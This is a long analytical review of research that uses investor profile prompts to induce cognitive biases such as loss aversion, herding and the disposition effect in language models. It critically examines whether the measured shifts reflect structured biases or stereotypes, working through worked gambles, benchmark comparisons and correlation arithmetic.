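# Inducing Cognitive Biases in Language Models with Profile Prompts, and Testing Whether the Biases Are Structured or Stereotyped

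## What a bias profile is, and how a structured bias would differ from a stereotype

A bias profile is a short text that tells a language model what kind of decision-maker to be, such as an investor who finds losses particularly painful or one who trusts the judgement of the crowd. Researchers place the profile before a question, usually about money, and compare the model's answers with those it gives without the profile. It is fairly easy to show that the answers often shift toward the bias the profile describes. It is harder to tell whether the shift grows and shrinks with the circumstances, as the bias does when psychologists measure it in people, or whether the model is only imitating a stereotype of a nervous or reckless person.

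A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a huge amount of writing to predict the next word (strictly the next token, which may be part of a word), and then usually train it further on human ratings of its answers so that it follows instructions. The user supplies text, called the prompt, and the model predicts a word, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) explain in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* that a setting called temperature controls how random the choice of word is, and that at zero the model always picks the most likely word. Above zero, the same question can get different answers, so experimenters often ask it a hundred times and report the share of each answer.

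A profile is part of the prompt, so it doesn't change the model's trained parameters, and deleting it removes its effect. Horton and colleagues, who use the word "persona", write profiles of a single sentence, such as "You are a socialist" or "You only care about fairness between players". *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters* (Yee and Koh, 2026) describes types of investor; the loss-averse one focuses on protecting capital. This wording gives an outlook without prescribing a particular action, which is the right choice. If a prompt tells the model to refuse every gamble, its refusals show only that it follows instructions. "You only care about your own payoff" comes close to such an instruction when one option plainly pays more.

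### Describing the decision-maker, or slanting the question

A model can also give a biased answer without a profile, because of how the question is worded. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) collected 2.8 million responses to such questions from 45 models, and average rates of bias-consistent answers ranged from 17.8% to 57.3%. One example says that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstate highways last year, then asks how many people live in Florida. An answer in the hundreds of thousands shows that the first number influenced the model, since the true figure is over 20 million. *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts* (Sun and Kok, 2024) added a slanted sentence to the end of ordinary test questions, like one a user with a fixed belief might write. Accuracy fell in all four models tested.

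In both studies the experimenters changed the question. With a profile, the question stays the same and the description of the person answering it changes. A researcher can combine the two methods by showing a model an arbitrary starting price and asking for a valuation, once with a loss-averse profile and once without. Any effect the starting price has in both runs comes from the question. Only the difference between the runs is an induced bias, meaning a shift that a profile causes in the model's choices toward a named cognitive bias.

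### The biases themselves

Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. The loss aversion coefficient, λ, is the ratio of the two weights, so a $100 loss weighs the same as a $100 gain at λ = 1 and twice as much at λ = 2. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, modeled this with a value function, v(x) = x^α for gains and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses, and found a median λ of 2.25 among 25 graduate students. That figure remains a common benchmark, though it is probably a little high. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10.

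Herding, which means following others instead of one's own information, isn't always a mistake. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes a case where Ann, Bob and Carol decide in turn whether to adopt something, each with a private and imperfect signal of its worth. If Ann and Bob have both adopted, Carol's best choice is to adopt too, even when her own signal is unfavorable. So a herding bias has to mean giving the crowd more weight than its information justifies, and an experiment that only counts how often a model sides with the majority can misclassify good inference as bias.

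Overconfidence covers at least three errors, which *The trouble with overconfidence* (2008) distinguishes: overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to others, and being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. These errors don't always occur together. On hard tasks, people overestimate how well they did but still believe that others did better. A profile that just says "overconfident" therefore doesn't specify which error it means. Yee and Koh use the third, where a trader treats a signal with variance σ² as though its variance were σ²/κ, with κ above 1.

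In anchoring, a starting number pulls a later estimate toward it, as in the Florida question. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes it as adjustment from an initial value that tends to stop short. Framing is a change of preference when the same problem is worded differently. *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981) demonstrated it for choices about money and human lives. Knipper and colleagues give a variant with two surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and the other with an 83% success rate. The second sounds better, but an 11% mortality rate means that 89% of the first surgeon's patients survive.

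### Simulated people, and the worry about caricature

The practice grew out of attempts to use models as cheap stand-ins for people. Economists who simulate markets need traders with different biases, and have mostly had to invent the traders' rules themselves. Yee and Koh want to use profiles to supply the biases. Survey researchers want simulated respondents. Work from before 2025 used models that are now long out of date, but it set the terms of the discussion. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) describes two early studies. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 detailed American life stories and called the results "silicon samples". Aher and colleagues used models in place of the participants in classic laboratory studies, and called these "Turing experiments".

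In a paper first circulated in 2023 and since revised, Horton and colleagues describe a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 after a storm. They had GPT-4 rate the fairness of the rise under six political profiles and four new prices, from $16 to $100. GPT-4 condemned the rises under the left-wing profiles and was more tolerant under the right-wing ones, and it generally gave bigger rises worse ratings. The experimenters then tried to overturn this result with ten translations, ten rewordings (a bakery before a holiday, for example) and ten vignettes that GPT-4 had written to change its answers under the same profiles. Translation blurred the political ordering somewhat, but none of the variations reversed it.

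This is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on one famous question about snow shovels. It is weak evidence against a stereotype, because a caricature of a socialist would also condemn price rises in eleven languages. In about half the combinations of profile and price, all 100 answers were identical, and a hundred real socialists or libertarians would be very unlikely to agree so completely.

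Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, defined caricature in a way that can be measured. They compared a model's answers in three conditions: as a named persona on a topic, as an unspecified "person" on the same topic, and as the persona with no topic. If a classifier cannot distinguish the persona's answers on the topic from the unspecified person's, there is no caricature. If it can, a second score measures where the persona's answers fall between the unspecified person's answers on the topic (0) and the persona's answers with no topic (1). When asked about computers and electronics, GPT-4 in the role of a nonbinary person wrote about identity and activism, while the unspecified "person" wrote about computers. They found caricature was worst for political and marginalised groups and for broad, uncontroversial topics.

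On this account, a model's answers are flawed when they depend on the persona and hardly at all on the topic. They can reasonably differ from the model's default answers, since people with different backgrounds do hold different opinions. The same worry applies to bias profiles. If a model is prompted to act as a cautious investor, its answers might depend on that profile and hardly at all on the terms of the gamble.

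Adding detail to a persona doesn't reliably help either. Taday Morocho and colleagues gave two open models up to eight demographic facts about each real American respondent. Compared with asking the same questions without the facts, this did not clearly improve how well the models' answers matched that person's survey answers overall, and in many cases the match got worse. The models were small (Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B), so the finding may not apply to stronger ones.

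### Three explanations of an induced bias

Suppose a loss-averse profile makes a model refuse more gambles. This could be a structured bias, meaning that the change varies with the circumstances as the theory of loss aversion predicts, and leaves unrelated choices alone. A model could have such a bias without feeling anything about losses, and could have learnt the pattern from economics textbooks. Horton and colleagues compare two students before a game theory exam. The bad student has memorised that both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and is lost when the payoffs change. The better student also relies on memory, but has memorised what an equilibrium is and so can work out the answer from the payoffs of a new game.

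Alternatively, any bias profile might set off the same generic stereotype of an "irrational person". The loss-averse profile would then also make the model copy the crowd and cling to anchors. Changes in a judgement or bias that the profile does not describe are off-target effects. One profile that Horton and colleagues used, "you are very bad at math", may have had such effects. Their three more capable models often valued gambles near the mathematical average, but under this profile they showed most clearly the human pattern of overrating small chances and underrating large ones. The profile mentions neither risk nor loss. Horton and colleagues think that the models had learnt how people cope with complexity, but a general picture of how muddled people gamble might produce the same answers.

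The remaining explanation is a bias-specific stereotype, in which each profile produces a fixed habit regardless of the circumstances. For example, the overconfident trader would always buy, the herding trader would always copy others, and the loss-averse trader would always stay in cash.

Evidence against the generic stereotype does not show that a bias is structured, because the model could be following a separate stereotype for each bias. If an overconfident profile lowers copying and a herding profile raises it, the two profiles do not trigger one common pattern, but two fixed habits would produce the same difference. Even a relation between biases that theory predicts, such as overconfident traders paying less attention to the crowd, could come from the stereotype, because ignoring other people is part of the popular image of overconfidence. To separate a bias-specific stereotype from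 a structured bias, the experimenter has to keep the profile fixed and change the circumstances.

### One gamble and two kinds of caution

Take a coin toss that pays $X on heads and costs $100 on tails. To keep the arithmetic simple, let value be linear in money apart from the extra weight on losses (α = β = 1), and let the agent take probabilities at face value. The gamble is then worth

½·X − ½·λ·100,

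and the agent accepts when this is above zero, which means when X > 100λ. With λ = 1 any prize over $100 will do. With λ = 2.25 the prize has to exceed $225. The threshold scales with the stake, so the same agent wants more than $22.50 to risk $10 and more than $2,250 to risk $1,000.

The same agent is then offered a choice between a sure $40 and a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Neither option can produce a loss, so λ does not affect the choice. The agent tosses the coin because the average payoff of $50 is more than the sure $40. A stereotyped "cautious investor" takes the sure $40, and also refuses the first gamble at any X.

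| Offer | λ = 1 | λ = 2.25 | Stereotyped cautious investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win $150 or lose $100 | accepts | refuses | refuses |
| Win $300 or lose $100 | accepts | accepts | refuses |
| Win $30 or lose $10 | accepts | accepts | refuses |
| Sure $40, or a toss for $100 or nothing | tosses | tosses | takes the $40 |

The top row is the trap. An experiment that consisted only of such gambles would report loss aversion in both of the right-hand columns.

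People follow the theory roughly. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what prize would make a coin toss acceptable, the median answers were $61, $101, $202 and $280 for possible losses of $25, $50, $100 and $150, or about twice the loss. (The 2.25 comes from fitting the full model, with curved value and distorted probabilities, and need not match these ratios.) In another problem, the students wanted a prize about $62 larger in return for a possible loss $30 larger, a ratio of 2.07. When Tversky and Kahneman raised every outcome by $70, so that nobody could lose anything, the ratio fell to 0.97. In another pair of problems it fell from 2.01 to 1.35. The students also showed no general trait of risk aversion across different kinds of gamble, so an investor who is cautious about everything does not represent them well.

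The median student valued a 50% chance of $100 at only $36, so a typical person may well take the sure $40 out of ordinary caution about uncertain gains, without any loss aversion. The test is therefore whether the profile changes the choice. λ is irrelevant only if the agent counts gains and losses from where it stood before the offer. An agent that treats the $40 as already its own faces a toss between gaining $60 and losing $40, and it keeps the money if λ is above 1.5. A careful prompt tells the agent to count gains and losses from its position before the offer.

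Errors in this kind of arithmetic can spoil a test question. Knipper and colleagues illustrate the overweighting of losses with a choice between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. They count the sure coins as the biased choice. With linear value and λ = 2.25, the gamble is still worth 160 − 22.5 = 137.5 coins, and loss aversion alone would lead someone to refuse it only if λ were above 6. Someone who takes the sure coins is probably showing a different kind of caution, such as underrating an 80% chance.

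### Tests that follow from the gamble

Experimenters use several kinds of test to tell these explanations apart, and the coin toss shows what each one looks for.

- Dose-response is the question of whether a stronger profile produces a proportionately stronger bias. As the profile goes from "losses bother you slightly" to "losses bother you a great deal", the acceptable prize should climb step by step, whereas a fixed habit gives flat refusal from the first mention of losses.
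- An agent with λ = 2.25 in coin tosses should show a comparable aversion in other tasks, for example when it decides whether to sell a share at a loss. Consistency across tasks is evidence against a habit that belongs only to questions that look like gambles.
- Relations between biases come in when the agent also learns that most other investors refused the $300 toss. An overconfident profile should make that news count for less and a herding profile should make it count for more, while a generic stereotype moves both the same way.
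- An adversarial scenario is a case built so that the stereotyped response and the response to the facts differ. A toss for $1,000 against a loss of $100 is one, because an agent with λ = 2.25 accepts it easily and the stereotyped cautious investor still refuses.
- In an invariance test the right answer does not depend on the induced trait, as with the sure $40 when the starting point is clear. A structured bias should leave that choice where it was.
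- The no-profile baseline is the same model on the same task with the profile removed. Without it, a model that takes the sure $40 anyway would seem to owe its caution to the profile.
- Paraphrases change the wording of the profile or the gamble and keep the meaning. If "losses hurt you more than gains please you" gives a very different threshold from "you find losses particularly painful", the experiment has measured the effect of a phrase.

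## Eight biases induced with investor profiles: the design and the measured shifts

Economic models of asset prices need numbers such as λ, and estimates from human subjects vary widely. In *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models*, the May revision of the study mentioned above, Yee and Koh (2026) propose measuring such numbers in language models given profiles and using them in market simulations. They report that the profiles shifted all eight biases they tested, four of them to human levels or beyond. The profiles clearly changed the answers, but the paper overstates how well they worked.

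### The experiments

The six profiles include a rational investor as the baseline, along with a loss-averse, a herding-prone and an extrapolative investor (one who expects recent price moves to continue). Yee and Koh gave the profiles to four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each of the eight biases has 2,400 observations, for a total of 19,200. The abstract's figure of 24,000 would be consistent with including a fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yee and Koh dropped that model because 15 to 25% of its answers had formatting faults and about 8% stopped mid-sentence. The simulated investors are repeated runs of the same four models, so 2,400 observations carry much less information than responses from 2,400 people would.

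The questions use invented assets with names such as K427, so that a model can't rely on its memory of real share prices. For each asset, Yee and Koh generated 24 months of returns with a standard random-growth model fitted to US stock data, and kept only price paths whose returns passed a statistical test of similarity to real returns. A classifier distinguished the invented data from real data with 52.3% accuracy, barely better than guessing. A model could still recognise the experiment itself, since textbooks contain many examples of coin tosses with a gain on one side and a loss on the other.

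Each experiment reduces the answers to one number:

- Loss aversion is λ, estimated from the gambles that the model accepts and refuses.
- The herding rate is the share of cases in which the model sides with the majority against its own private signal. Yee and Koh estimate that correct use of the evidence would give about 0.30 in such designs.
- Extrapolation, θ, is the strength of the link between past returns and the returns that the model forecasts.
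- Anchoring is the correlation between a starting number and the model's valuation.
- For overconfidence, the model gives ranges that should contain the outcome 80% of the time. Coverage is the share that do, so a figure below 0.80 means overconfidence.
- The disposition effect is the habit of selling shares that have gained and keeping those that have lost. The disposition ratio divides the proportion of gains that an investor cashes in by the proportion of losses, and 1 means no preference.
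- Probability weighting is the share of choices that go to a lottery-like asset, with a small chance of a large payoff, when all the assets have the same expected return.
- Representativeness is the weight that the model gives to an exciting company story, divided by the weight it gives to equivalent financial facts.

| Measure | No bias | Human benchmark | Reported shift | Mean of the four models | Label |
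|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion (λ) | 1 | 2.25 | 1.12 → 3.00 | 1.42 → 2.64 | Strong |
| Herding rate | about 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.61 → 0.90 | 0.61 → 0.83 | Strong |
| Extrapolation (θ) | near 0 | 0.60 | 0.44 → 0.88 | 0.49 → 0.77 | Strong |
| Anchoring | 0 | 0.43 | 0.61 → 0.67 | 0.61 → 0.67 | Strong |
| Overconfidence (coverage) | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.47 → 0.30 | 0.44 → 0.33 | Directional |
| Disposition ratio | 1 | 1.60 | 0.06 → 0.21 | 0.06 → 0.18 | Weak |
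| Probability weighting | undefined | 0.35 | 0.12 → 0.30 | 0.14 → 0.25 | Moderate |
| Representativeness | 1 | 1.65 | 0.15 → 1.08 | 0.42 → 0.95 | Weak |

The first number in each shift comes from the rational profile and the second from a biased one. The paper describes the reported values as means over the whole sample, but its breakdown by model contradicts this. The λ values of 1.12 and 3.00 are GPT-4o-mini's, as are the figures for extrapolation, disposition, probability weighting and representativeness. The herding shift starts at the mean of the four models and ends at GPT-4o-mini's 0.90. The fifth column gives the shifts averaged from the breakdown, with a rise in λ of 1.22 instead of 1.88.

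### Differences between the models

The loss-averse profile raised λ by 1.88 in GPT-4o-mini and 1.67 in GPT-4o, but by 0.70 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.64 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gemini's scores are high mostly because they started high, with λ at 1.90 under the rational profile, though Yee and Koh count it among the most responsive models. Under the biased profiles, two of Gemini's measures moved the wrong way, with probability weighting falling from 0.30 to 0.28 and representativeness from 1.08 to 1.02. GPT-4o's coverage barely changed (0.32 to 0.31). GPT-4o-mini's results fit Yee and Koh's suggestion that smaller models are easier to steer, but Claude 3.5 Haiku is also small and responded least.

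They also argue that loss aversion, herding and extrapolation vary little between models, while disposition and representativeness vary a lot. They report a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) below 0.20 for the first group and above 0.40 for the second. But the contrast depends on the profile. Under the biased profiles, the coefficient is 0.15 for loss aversion and 0.16 for representativeness, so the two measures are about equally consistent. The high figures for the second group come from the rational profile.

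The parameters were much noisier at a temperature of 1.0, where their coefficient of variation was between 0.30 and 0.45, than at 0, 0.5 and 0.7, where it stayed below 0.15. Yee and Koh recommend temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7.

The check on model versions is weaker. Yee and Koh take a correlation of 0.87 across parameters between GPT-4o and an earlier GPT-4 as a sign of stability. But λ is always above 1 and the disposition ratio always close to 0, so almost any two models will correlate strongly across the eight measures. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are made by different companies, correlate at about 0.92 under the rational profile.

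### Four conditions for a usable instrument

Yee and Koh set four conditions for using profiles as a measuring instrument. Write b(s) for the bias measured under a profile of strength s, and h for the human benchmark. The conditions then come to roughly this:

- Monotonicity: a stronger profile gives a stronger bias, so s₁ < s₂ implies b(s₁) < b(s₂).
- Range: profiles can reach human values, so min b ≤ h ≤ max b.
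- Stability: the standard deviation of b is small relative to its mean when the model, the temperature or the sample changes.
- Coherence: the correlation between two measured biases, corr(bᵢ, bⱼ), has the sign that theory predicts.

The paper claims monotonicity for its four "strong" biases, but reports only two points for each, the rational profile and the biased one. Two points can't be evidence of monotonicity, because any two different numbers form an increasing or decreasing sequence. Testing it for loss aversion would require at least mild, medium and severe versions of the loss-averse profile. Without them, we can't tell whether λ rises gradually from 1.12 to 3.00 or jumps at once, as it would if the profile triggered a fixed habit.

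The range between the two measured values includes the human value for λ, herding and extrapolation, so a milder profile might reproduce human behavior on these biases if the response is gradual. The two reported profiles don't span the human value for anchoring, because even the rational investor anchors at 0.61, compared with 0.43 for humans. Results for individual models are also less consistent than the summary. Claude 3.5 Haiku's λ reaches only 2.10, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's herding starts at 0.78, already above the human rate. Yee and Koh assess coherence through correlations between the biases, supplemented by scenarios designed to detect stereotyped answers.

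The labels in the last column do not follow the paper's definitions. "Strong" means that the induced value is within 20% of the human benchmark, "moderate" means within 50%, and "weak" means that only the direction is right. The four biases labeled "strong" miss their benchmarks by 33% (loss aversion), 29% (herding), 47% (extrapolation) and 56% (anchoring). Only probability weighting, at 14% below its benchmark, meets the standard for "strong", but it is labeled "moderate". Representativeness misses by 35%, which meets the standard for "moderate", but it is labeled "weak". With the four-model means, loss aversion and herding would qualify as "strong", at 17% and 18%, but extrapolation and anchoring still would not.

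Overshooting may be harmless if a profile that is too strong can be toned down. This is a reasonable defence of the range condition, but it requires a graded response, which the paper doesn't report, and it changes what "strong" means. The benchmark for λ is also questionable. Yee and Koh say they chose benchmarks with at least 100 participants and list 300 for Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25, but that estimate came from 25 students. An induced λ of 3.00 is 53% above the pooled mean of 1.955 that Brown and colleagues found.

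### Less human is not the same as more rational

Yee and Koh conclude that models have a "rationality bias", meaning that without a biased profile they are closer to the rational ideal than people are. Their explanation is that training texts mostly present biases as mistakes to avoid, and that the models have learned this. *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models*, a conference abstract by Yee and Sharma from the same project, also reports less bias than in humans on most measures. Six of the eight baseline values are below the human benchmarks. The other two, overconfidence and anchoring, are above them, but Yee and Koh acknowledge only overconfidence as an exception.

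Several of the six are also far from rational. The baseline herding rate of 0.61 is below the human 0.70, but about twice the 0.30 that correct reasoning would give. With a disposition ratio of 0.06, the model sells losing investments about 17 times as readily as winning ones, while an unbiased investor would have a ratio of 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku's ratio is 0.00. Perhaps the models are following the familiar advice to cut losses and let profits run, which would itself be a fixed habit.

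The biased profile raises the ratio to 0.21. Yee and Koh call this a weak disposition effect, but the model still sells losers nearly five times as readily as winners, so the profile has made a strong opposite bias somewhat less extreme. In the breakdown by model, the only baseline values close to a neutral point are λ in the two GPT models (1.12 and 1.18) and representativeness in Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.08).

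The study also lacks a baseline without a profile. The "baseline" model plays a rational investor, so its answers partly reflect that profile. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested a similar instruction in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. When they asked models to think of themselves as rational investors who maximise expected utility, the answers became modestly more rational and less human-like. The rational profile probably accounts for some of the difference between Yee and Koh's two columns.

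### A market of formulas

Yee and Koh put θ into a simulated market with one asset to find out whether the induced values matter beyond the questionnaire. The asset's value v follows a random walk. Rational traders forecast that v will stay the same, and extrapolative traders forecast v_t + θ(v_t − v_{t−1}). Both groups buy more when their forecast is further above the price. Momentum here is the average correlation between the asset's returns and its returns one to six months later.

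With θ = 0.88, GPT-4o-mini's value under the extrapolative profile, the reported momentum is 0.18. The human value of θ = 0.60 gives 0.12, which is closer to the 0.14 for US shares from 1965 to 1989. Momentum peaks after two months with the model's θ and after three with the human one, compared with three to six months in real markets.

These results are hard to reconcile with the printed equations. If the two groups' demands balance, the price is the average of their forecasts, p_t = v_t + ½θ(v_t − v_{t−1}). Write ε_t for the change in value at time t. The price then changes by

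(1 + θ/2)ε_t − (θ/2)ε_{t−1}.

A positive shock pushes the price too high in one period, and the price falls back in the next. Successive price changes are therefore negatively correlated, at about −0.28 when θ = 0.88, and changes further apart are uncorrelated. (The paper writes the price as half the sum of the two demands, which is not a clearing condition but leads to the same correlations.) Momentum over six months must come from something in the simulation that is not in the equations.

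Even a perfect match would be little evidence about the profile, because the simulated traders follow formulas and no language model takes part. The simulation would give the same output if 0.88 came from a survey or a guess. The human comparison also wrongly uses a correlation as a slope. Its benchmark of 0.60 is the correlation between forecasts and past returns, which equals the slope only when the two vary by the same amount.

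### How biased are models without a profile?

All four models are now old, so newer measurements without a bias profile are a better guide. On loss aversion, they mostly support Yee and Koh. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) offered nine models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a choice between a sure amount and an even-odds gamble. The estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. Five of the models took the gamble on at least 94% of the trials where it had the higher expected value. When the expected values were equal, most models usually took the sure amount, so they were somewhat cautious without being very loss-averse.

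Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found a λ of 1.09 for GPT-4o with no profile, close to the 1.18 that Yee and Koh measured with their rational profile, so the missing no-profile baseline probably makes little difference for this model and this bias. It is unclear whether the model is less loss-averse than people, because estimates for people vary. Besides Brown and colleagues' mean, Yechiam and Tarabeih list a meta-analysis of 17 studies with a mean of 1.31. They also cite a re-analysis of Brown and colleagues' data, co-written by Yechiam, that found only 1.07 for gambles with gains and losses of equal size and no ordering. If the lower figures are right, people in simple gambles are not much more loss-averse than these models.

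The low λ is also easy to change. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave GPT-4o the abstract of one of these three papers and told it to answer using only that information. Its λ rose to 1.79 after the abstract of Brown and colleagues, and was 1.04 after the re-analysis that found almost no loss aversion. The paper with the middle estimate had an intermediate effect. This is closer to a dose-response test than anything Yee and Koh report, though the instruction to use only the abstract pushed the model toward copying it. In a separate experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih described invented results from either 43 or 10,583 people, and sample size made no significant difference. The larger sample should have had more effect if the model was weighing the evidence.

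Evidence on the other biases fits a general rationality bias less well. Yechiam and Tarabeih told GPT-4o and the open model Qwen 2.5 that two currencies had equal value and that people prefer 12 units of one to 11 of the other. Anyone would prefer the larger amount, so this preference is no evidence of which currency people like. Both models still favored the currency that people had chosen, though less so when favoring it would have halved their expected payoff.

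*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) contradicts Yee and Koh on the disposition effect. Ouyang and Sui let fourteen recent models trade a share in simulated markets, typically with 20 copies of one model over 20 periods, and told each trader to maximise its earnings. The traders showed a pronounced disposition effect, and their price forecasts relied heavily on recent returns. The setting may explain part of the difference, because the share has a constant fundamental value of 14. A price well above 14 is a good reason to sell, so a sensible trader could appear to show the disposition effect. Still, language models evidently don't always have a near-zero disposition ratio.

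Bini and colleagues put classic psychology questions to twelve models, all now old, and separated preferences (such as attitudes to risk) from beliefs (such as estimates of probability). Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers about preferences and more correct answers about beliefs. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six preference questions, compared with one for Claude 2. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten belief questions right, compared with two for Gemini 1.0 Pro. The newer models that Marks and Vollberg tested had a low λ, which suggests that the trend toward human-like preferences has not continued, at least for loss aversion, although the tasks differ.

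Knipper and colleagues found that representativeness and loss-related questions drew more biased answers than most other kinds, but representativeness has one of the lowest scores in Yee and Koh's baseline. The two representativeness tests have little in common. Knipper and colleagues ask, for example, which of two people is the therapist, given their clothes, while Yee and Koh's test involves weighing a company's story against its accounts.

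Some unprompted biases have no counterpart in finance textbooks. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini picked the first option in 79% of multiple-choice opinion questions, when chance would give about 37%. In an experiment that always lists the gamble first, this bias could look like a taste for risk, so the order of the options has to vary.

### Are the failures emotional?

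Yee and Koh argue that their weak results arise because profiles can induce biases that consist of beliefs and calculations, but not those that depend on feelings such as regret, pride or attachment to a holding, as the disposition effect does. A simpler explanation is that some profiles may not have described the bias being measured. Excluding the rational investor, there are five profiles for eight biases, so at least three biases share a profile with another or have none. A lack of emotion also would not explain a disposition ratio of 0.06, since an investor with no feelings about past gains and losses should have a ratio of 1.

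A newer paper on emotion, *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), also shows prompts failing in a different way. It used prompts that described an emotional state or scene, mainly with Qwen3-4B, a small open model that reasons in writing before it answers. Without such a prompt, the model followed expected value closely and showed little loss aversion. With a prompt for fear, it refused every gamble that could bring a loss, so λ could not be estimated, because the formula needs a boundary between accepted and refused gambles. The model also nearly always took a sure amount over a gamble with no possible loss, where loss aversion has no role.

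This is how the stereotyped cautious investor behaves. Milder wording did not reliably soften the effect, so a bias may not grow steadily with the strength of the prompt. When Tak and colleagues instead added a fear signal to the model's internal activations, the changes were smaller and more gradual, and the model still responded to the size of the payoff. The prompt therefore produced an emotional bias in the direction that studies of frightened people would predict, but made it far too strong. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) reports a less uniform effect for anger, which in some settings made models less sensitive to penalties in a gambling game.

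Marks and Vollberg's results give Yee and Koh some indirect support, because they suggest that a model's ratings of feelings have little to do with its choices. Marks and Vollberg asked the same nine models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose various sums. When each sum came in a separate prompt, eight of the nine rated gains as more intense than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash put large gains at the top of the scale and large losses only about halfway to the bottom. This difference largely disappeared in the models' choices. None of the models had a loss-averse profile, so it remains open whether a profile that raises λ would also change how bad a model rates a loss.

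## Do correlations and trick scenarios rule out a stereotype?

The study of eight investor biases (credited to Yee and Koh in one version and Yee and Sharma in another) offers correlations between the biases, and trick scenarios that a stereotyped investor should get wrong, as evidence that the profiles do more than evoke a stereotype of a bad investor. The correlations are evidence against a single generic stereotype, but a separate stereotype for each bias could explain much of the pattern. The scenarios vary in quality, and a stereotyped investor would pass some of them.

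### The argument from correlations

A correlation runs from −1 to +1, and a positive one means that agents with more of one bias tend to have more of the other. If every biased profile made the model play the same "irrational person", the biases would rise together, so every correlation would be positive. Yee and Sharma report a more varied pattern.

| Pair | Predicted | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| λ and disposition effect | positive | +0.42 |
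| Probability weighting and λ | positive | +0.38 |
| Overconfidence and herding | negative | −0.31 |
| λ and herding | zero or negative | −0.08 |
| Extrapolation and herding | zero | +0.05 |
| Anchoring and each other bias | zero | within ±0.12 |

They take the +0.42 correlation as a sign that one underlying trait governs behavior in both gambles and share sales. The −0.31 correlation fits models in which traders who overrate their own signals pay less attention to the crowd. They argue that an undifferentiated stereotype would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

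They are probably right on that narrow point. If all five biased profiles raised λ and herding by the full amounts that Yee and Sharma report, the two biases would correlate at about +0.35 across the sample, far from −0.08. But the table covers only 12 of the 28 possible pairs, and it pairs representativeness only with anchoring.

### What pooling does to a correlation

The correlations pool 2,400 agents from all six profiles and all four models. An agent is a numbered run of one model under one profile. Models retain nothing from one call to the next, as Yee and Sharma acknowledge, so agent 37 in the gambling experiment and agent 37 in the portfolio experiment share only a profile and a model, which they also share with 99 other agents. Unless the runs were matched in some other way, any correlation between the experiments must come from differences between the 24 combinations of profile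 and model.

It is possible to estimate how large a correlation these differences could create. Suppose a share p of the agents has a profile that raises two biases, by d₁ and d₂ standard deviations, and that the biases are unrelated among agents with the same profile. On a scatter plot, the agents form two round clouds, one above and to the right of the other, and a line through both slopes upward. The pooled correlation is

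r = p(1 − p)d₁d₂ / √{[1 + p(1 − p)d₁²] × [1 + p(1 − p)d₂²]}.

The reported shift in λ is 1.88, with an effect size of 1.82, and the reported shift in the disposition ratio is 0.15, with an effect size of 0.88. Dividing each shift by its effect size gives standard deviations of about 1.03 and 0.17. If one profile in six raises both biases, p(1 − p) is 0.139, the numerator is 0.222 and the denominator is 1.27, so r is about 0.175. If half the agents have the profile, r is 0.27.

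This illustration assumes that the same profile raised both biases, which Yee and Sharma do not say, and it gives a correlation below 0.42. Other profiles may also have moved both measures. Differences between the models would add a little to the correlation, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had both the highest λ and the highest disposition ratio under the rational profile. Still, a fair part of the reported correlation could arise even if the biases were not linked within a profile.

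The same kind of arithmetic nearly reproduces the correlation between λ and herding. If the loss-averse profile raised only λ and the herding profile raised only herding, the pooled correlation would be −0.07, and the reported value is −0.08. The same assumption also gives −0.07 for overconfidence and herding, but the reported value is −0.31, so the overconfident profile probably lowered herding too. A fall in the herding rate from 0.61 to about 0.34 under that profile would be enough to explain the difference. A trader who overrates a private signal might show such a fall, but a caricature of an overconfident trader who ignores everyone else would show it too.

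The p-values don't fit a sample of 2,400 independent agents either. With that many, a correlation of −0.08 would have a p-value below 0.001. Yee and Sharma report 0.18, which would fit a sample of about 280. They may have adjusted for the similarity of agents under the same profile and model, as they did when comparing average scores. That would be sensible, but it would mean there is much less evidence than 2,400 independent agents would provide.

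### Comparing agents within a profile

Yee and Sharma could test this explanation with their existing data by computing the correlations separately for each profile and model. If the +0.42 correlation falls to about zero, differences between the groups produced it. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) includes an analysis of this type, which keeps every combination of persona, model and prompting method separate because averaging over 75 personas can inflate the agreement between two measures.

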